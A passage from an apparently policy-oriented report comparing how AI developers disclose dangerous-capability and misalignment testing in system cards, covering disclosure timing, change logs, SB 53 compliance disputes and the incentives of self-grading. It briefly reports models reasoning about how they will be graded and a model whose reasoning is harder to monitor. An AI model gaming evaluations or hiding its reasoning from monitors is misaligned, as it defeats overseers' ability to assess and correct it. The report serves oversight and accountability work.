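- *Uplift trials.* None of the nine companies reported one for the model that the institute had selected.
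- *Independent review.* The institute found no outside check of a company's own dangerous capability tests for any of the nine models.
- *Risks before release.* Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use. It said that outsiders finished only after its staff had already been using the model widely for some time.

The finding on uplift trials depends heavily on which models the institute selected. For Anthropic it chose Opus 4.7, whose card has no trial. But in April 2026, within the period the index covers, Anthropic had reported two trials for the more capable Mythos Preview. The finding is fairer to OpenAI, which hadn't reported a randomised trial since GPT-5. Given what these trials cost and how long they take, a better indicator would be whether the company had cited a recent trial of a comparable model.

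The finding on independent review also needs a qualification, because outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's reasoning. METR and SecureBio have reviewed the company's Risk Reports, which consider several models together. But these reviews don't help a reader of one system card much if the reviewers never looked at the tests behind it.

OpenAI and Meta's published frameworks include their criteria for choosing risks, so one expert's complaint that companies don't discuss how they choose is too harsh on these two. Stelling and colleagues criticized them more precisely, finding that neither company explained why the risks it left out fail the criteria.

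### The developers compared

The institute's evidence allows a direct comparison of what six developers published about the models the institute selected. Z.ai represents China because the experts considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers. "Verdict" means the company published test results and a conclusion about the level of capability or risk. "Results only" means it published results without comparing them with a threshold.

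| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Verdict | Results only | Verdict | Verdict | Results only |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict | Results only | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict, as part of loss of control | Verdict, as part of loss of control | Nothing |
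| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Results only | Results only | Nothing | Results only | Results only |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Nothing | One score, not presented as a risk test | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Google DeepMind has the most complete row, but the experts graded it no higher than OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because of a lack of detail. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card was short and referred readers to a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for more about the tests. That saves work, but readers can't easily tell which details still apply. Google also changed the model after its final round of safety tests, though it described the changes.

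The company's manipulation test is a good example of what the others leave out. People talked with the model, and researchers measured how much their beliefs changed compared with those of people who got the same case without AI. The largest effect was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the level at which Google would investigate further. If 10% of people changed their minds without AI, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 29% did with it.

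xAI gave scores without saying what they meant for the release. Its card showed Grok 4.1 doing worse than its predecessor on both deception and manipulation, but assigned no risk level. This is better than silence, because outsiders can at least see the direction of change. It still leaves them guessing whether any score would have stopped the company.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find flaws in real software. The company presented the score as evidence of the model's skill. The same score could have gone into a risk assessment if Z.ai had said what level of ability it would find worrying.

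Chinese law explains some of this. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks or requires companies to test for them, although draft standards and government guidance mention biological weapons and loss of control. But Western companies began testing before any law required it, and Mistral, despite being based in the EU, had no published framework either. Mistral and Z.ai had both promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024.

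All six of these models are now dated, and the leading developers' newer summaries are longer. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon gives 15 pages to manipulation, 12 to weapons and seven to cyberattacks. Its sections on these three risks each include threat models and outside testing. It also lists the main assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control, a practice STREAM would probably favor.

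Google reported that AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly, but that AI was automating some parts of it while people stayed involved. Reporting these findings separately is more useful than giving a single verdict, because METR's main objection to Anthropic's argument was that research could speed up a lot before it was fully automated.

OpenAI's November card gives separate verdicts for two models released together, which reveals a difference that a shared verdict would have hidden. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level in self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

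Anthropic has been unusually open about verdicts it was unsure of. In its system card for Mythos 5, it concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A customer who read only the verdict would miss both of these statements, which are the most important part of the assessment.

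### Before, with or after release

Leading developers now usually publish their summary when they release the model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 and published its card on the same day, 17 November. It also published GPT-6 Astra's card on launch day, and had warned almost four weeks earlier that the model might have Critical cyber ability.

An early warning gives governments and security teams time to prepare, but it can't replace the card. Outsiders got most of the evidence only after customers could use the model.

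The cover of Google's report on Argon gives only the month, which makes it harder to check the order of events. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach on 13 October. An exact date would be easy to add to every report and would let readers check that testing and publication came before access.

xAI was late with Grok 4. It released the model in July 2025 without a card, although its framework promised to share the results of its tests. The card that eventually appeared was dated 20 August. Anyone who built a product on Grok 4 in those first weeks had to do so without the company's assessment.

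Sometimes a card leaves out one version of a model. In 2026, OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, the more powerful version. Even if a Pro version is the same model with more time to think, the extra time can raise its scores, so tests of the weaker version could understate what customers can do with the stronger one. The company should at least run its most important tests on both.

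Publishing on release day is also too late to inform anyone about internal use. By then, a company's staff may have used the model for weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage outside the company before any customer can use it.

### Corrections after publication

The Astra card has a public change log. Between 9 and 29 September, OpenAI recorded six changes:

| Date | Change |
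|---|---|
| 9 September | Explained which alignment tests it had built after training, and added limits on what they can establish |
| 9 September | Rewrote the section on models reasoning about how they will be graded, removed a chart and added examples |
| 22 September | Corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because of an error in the set-up |
| 22 September | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
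| 22 September | Noted that it had updated some alignment tests and put Astra's new results in the appendix |
| 29 September | Added an appendix on its "dots" agents |

Only the HealthBench entry is clearly a correction of wrong numbers. It doesn't affect any verdict on catastrophic risk, and no entry changes Astra's scores in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. This is mildly reassuring, though a lack of corrections can also mean nobody outside the company had enough detail to find a mistake.

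In the first entry, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The card had been public for six days by then, and people who had read it, or news stories based on it, may never have seen the qualification. Astra's good behaviour was OpenAI's main argument that the model wouldn't act harmfully on its own, so the first version should have included the qualification.

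The log gives reasons for most changes but omits the old figures. To see how far the HealthBench scores moved, a reader has to find a saved copy of the original card. Printing the old and new values side by side or keeping every version online would solve this.

Not every changed score is a correction. OpenAI warns that when it compares a new model with an old one, the old model's scores may come from a later version of that model and differ from those published at launch. Someone who takes GPT-5.6 Sol's score from its own card and Astra's from the Astra card could therefore mistake an update to Sol, or to the test, for a difference between the two models. It is safest to compare scores from the same card.

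Companies also revise their frameworks, and a log of changes matters at least as much for those. Stelling and colleagues found that some promises had become weaker without a clear explanation. When a company doesn't list and justify its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it learned something or just made its rules easier to meet.

### Disputes over whether a release broke the rules

The best-known dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. As the Midas Project read the company's framework, any such model needed safeguards against acting harmfully on its own, and OpenAI had released this one without them.

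OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy. It said its proxy tests and experts had found no such ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The office of California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

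Both readings were reasonable, which is a problem for a document that the law treats as binding. OpenAI's reply was also hard to check because long-range autonomy is one of its research categories, which have no thresholds, so outsiders had no fixed standard to compare the model with. If a company can avoid a duty by finding that a model lacks some ability, it should define that ability before testing.

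According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August 2025, no longer had those thresholds, so outsiders can't accuse xAI of breaking them. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, since a draft isn't a commitment and the thresholds may have been too low. But a company that removes a threshold after its model has exceeded it should explain why.

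A late or missing card would now be a clearer violation than the wording in these disputes. SB 53 requires a report by the day of release, and anyone can check whether a company met that deadline. Grok 4 came out before the law took effect, so xAI broke only its own promise. A missing card for a Pro version is a less clear case, because the law requires a report only if the version counts as a new or substantially modified model.

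In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. This was the strongest official action against a release that year, and it had nothing to do with the quality of a summary. A government that believes a model is dangerous can therefore act without showing that the developer broke its own framework.

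### Can companies grade themselves?

Developers choose the tests, run them, interpret the scores and decide what to publish. The Future of Life Institute argues that this gives them a reason to under-report alarming results or test under lenient conditions, since a bad result can delay a profitable release. One of its experts accused companies of "safety-washing", or marketing their products as safer than rivals' when the differences in the largest risks are marginal.

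A summary could be more reassuring than the evidence even if the company doesn't lie. The company can choose a high threshold, stop elicitation early, or put an awkward result in an appendix. Each choice may be defensible by itself, and the people making it may believe that the model is safe.

Companies have published some unfavorable findings about their own models. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber danger, "Critical", and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. However, a "Critical" rating is also a sign to customers that a model is extremely capable, so publishing one has some marketing value. Admissions without that value are more convincing evidence of candor. For example, OpenAI disclosed in the overview of the Astra card that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

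Companies can also reply that false statements now carry legal penalties. SB 53 bans misleading claims, with fines of up to $1 million each, so a company's lawyers have a reason to ask whether the tests support each sentence in a summary. A scandal would probably cost the company far more than the fine.

The fine is small. The law's stricter duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. The ban also does little about selective reporting, because a company that accurately describes a weak test has told the truth. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith that turn out to be wrong.

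Illinois has gone further with a law, SB 315, that will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

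Such an audit should catch a company that skips a promised test or misreports its result, but it may miss a poor test, because the auditor judges whether the developer met its legal duties, including those in its own framework. A company with vague thresholds would therefore pass more easily. The audits will work best if legislators or regulators also set minimum standards for the tests and for what companies must report about them.
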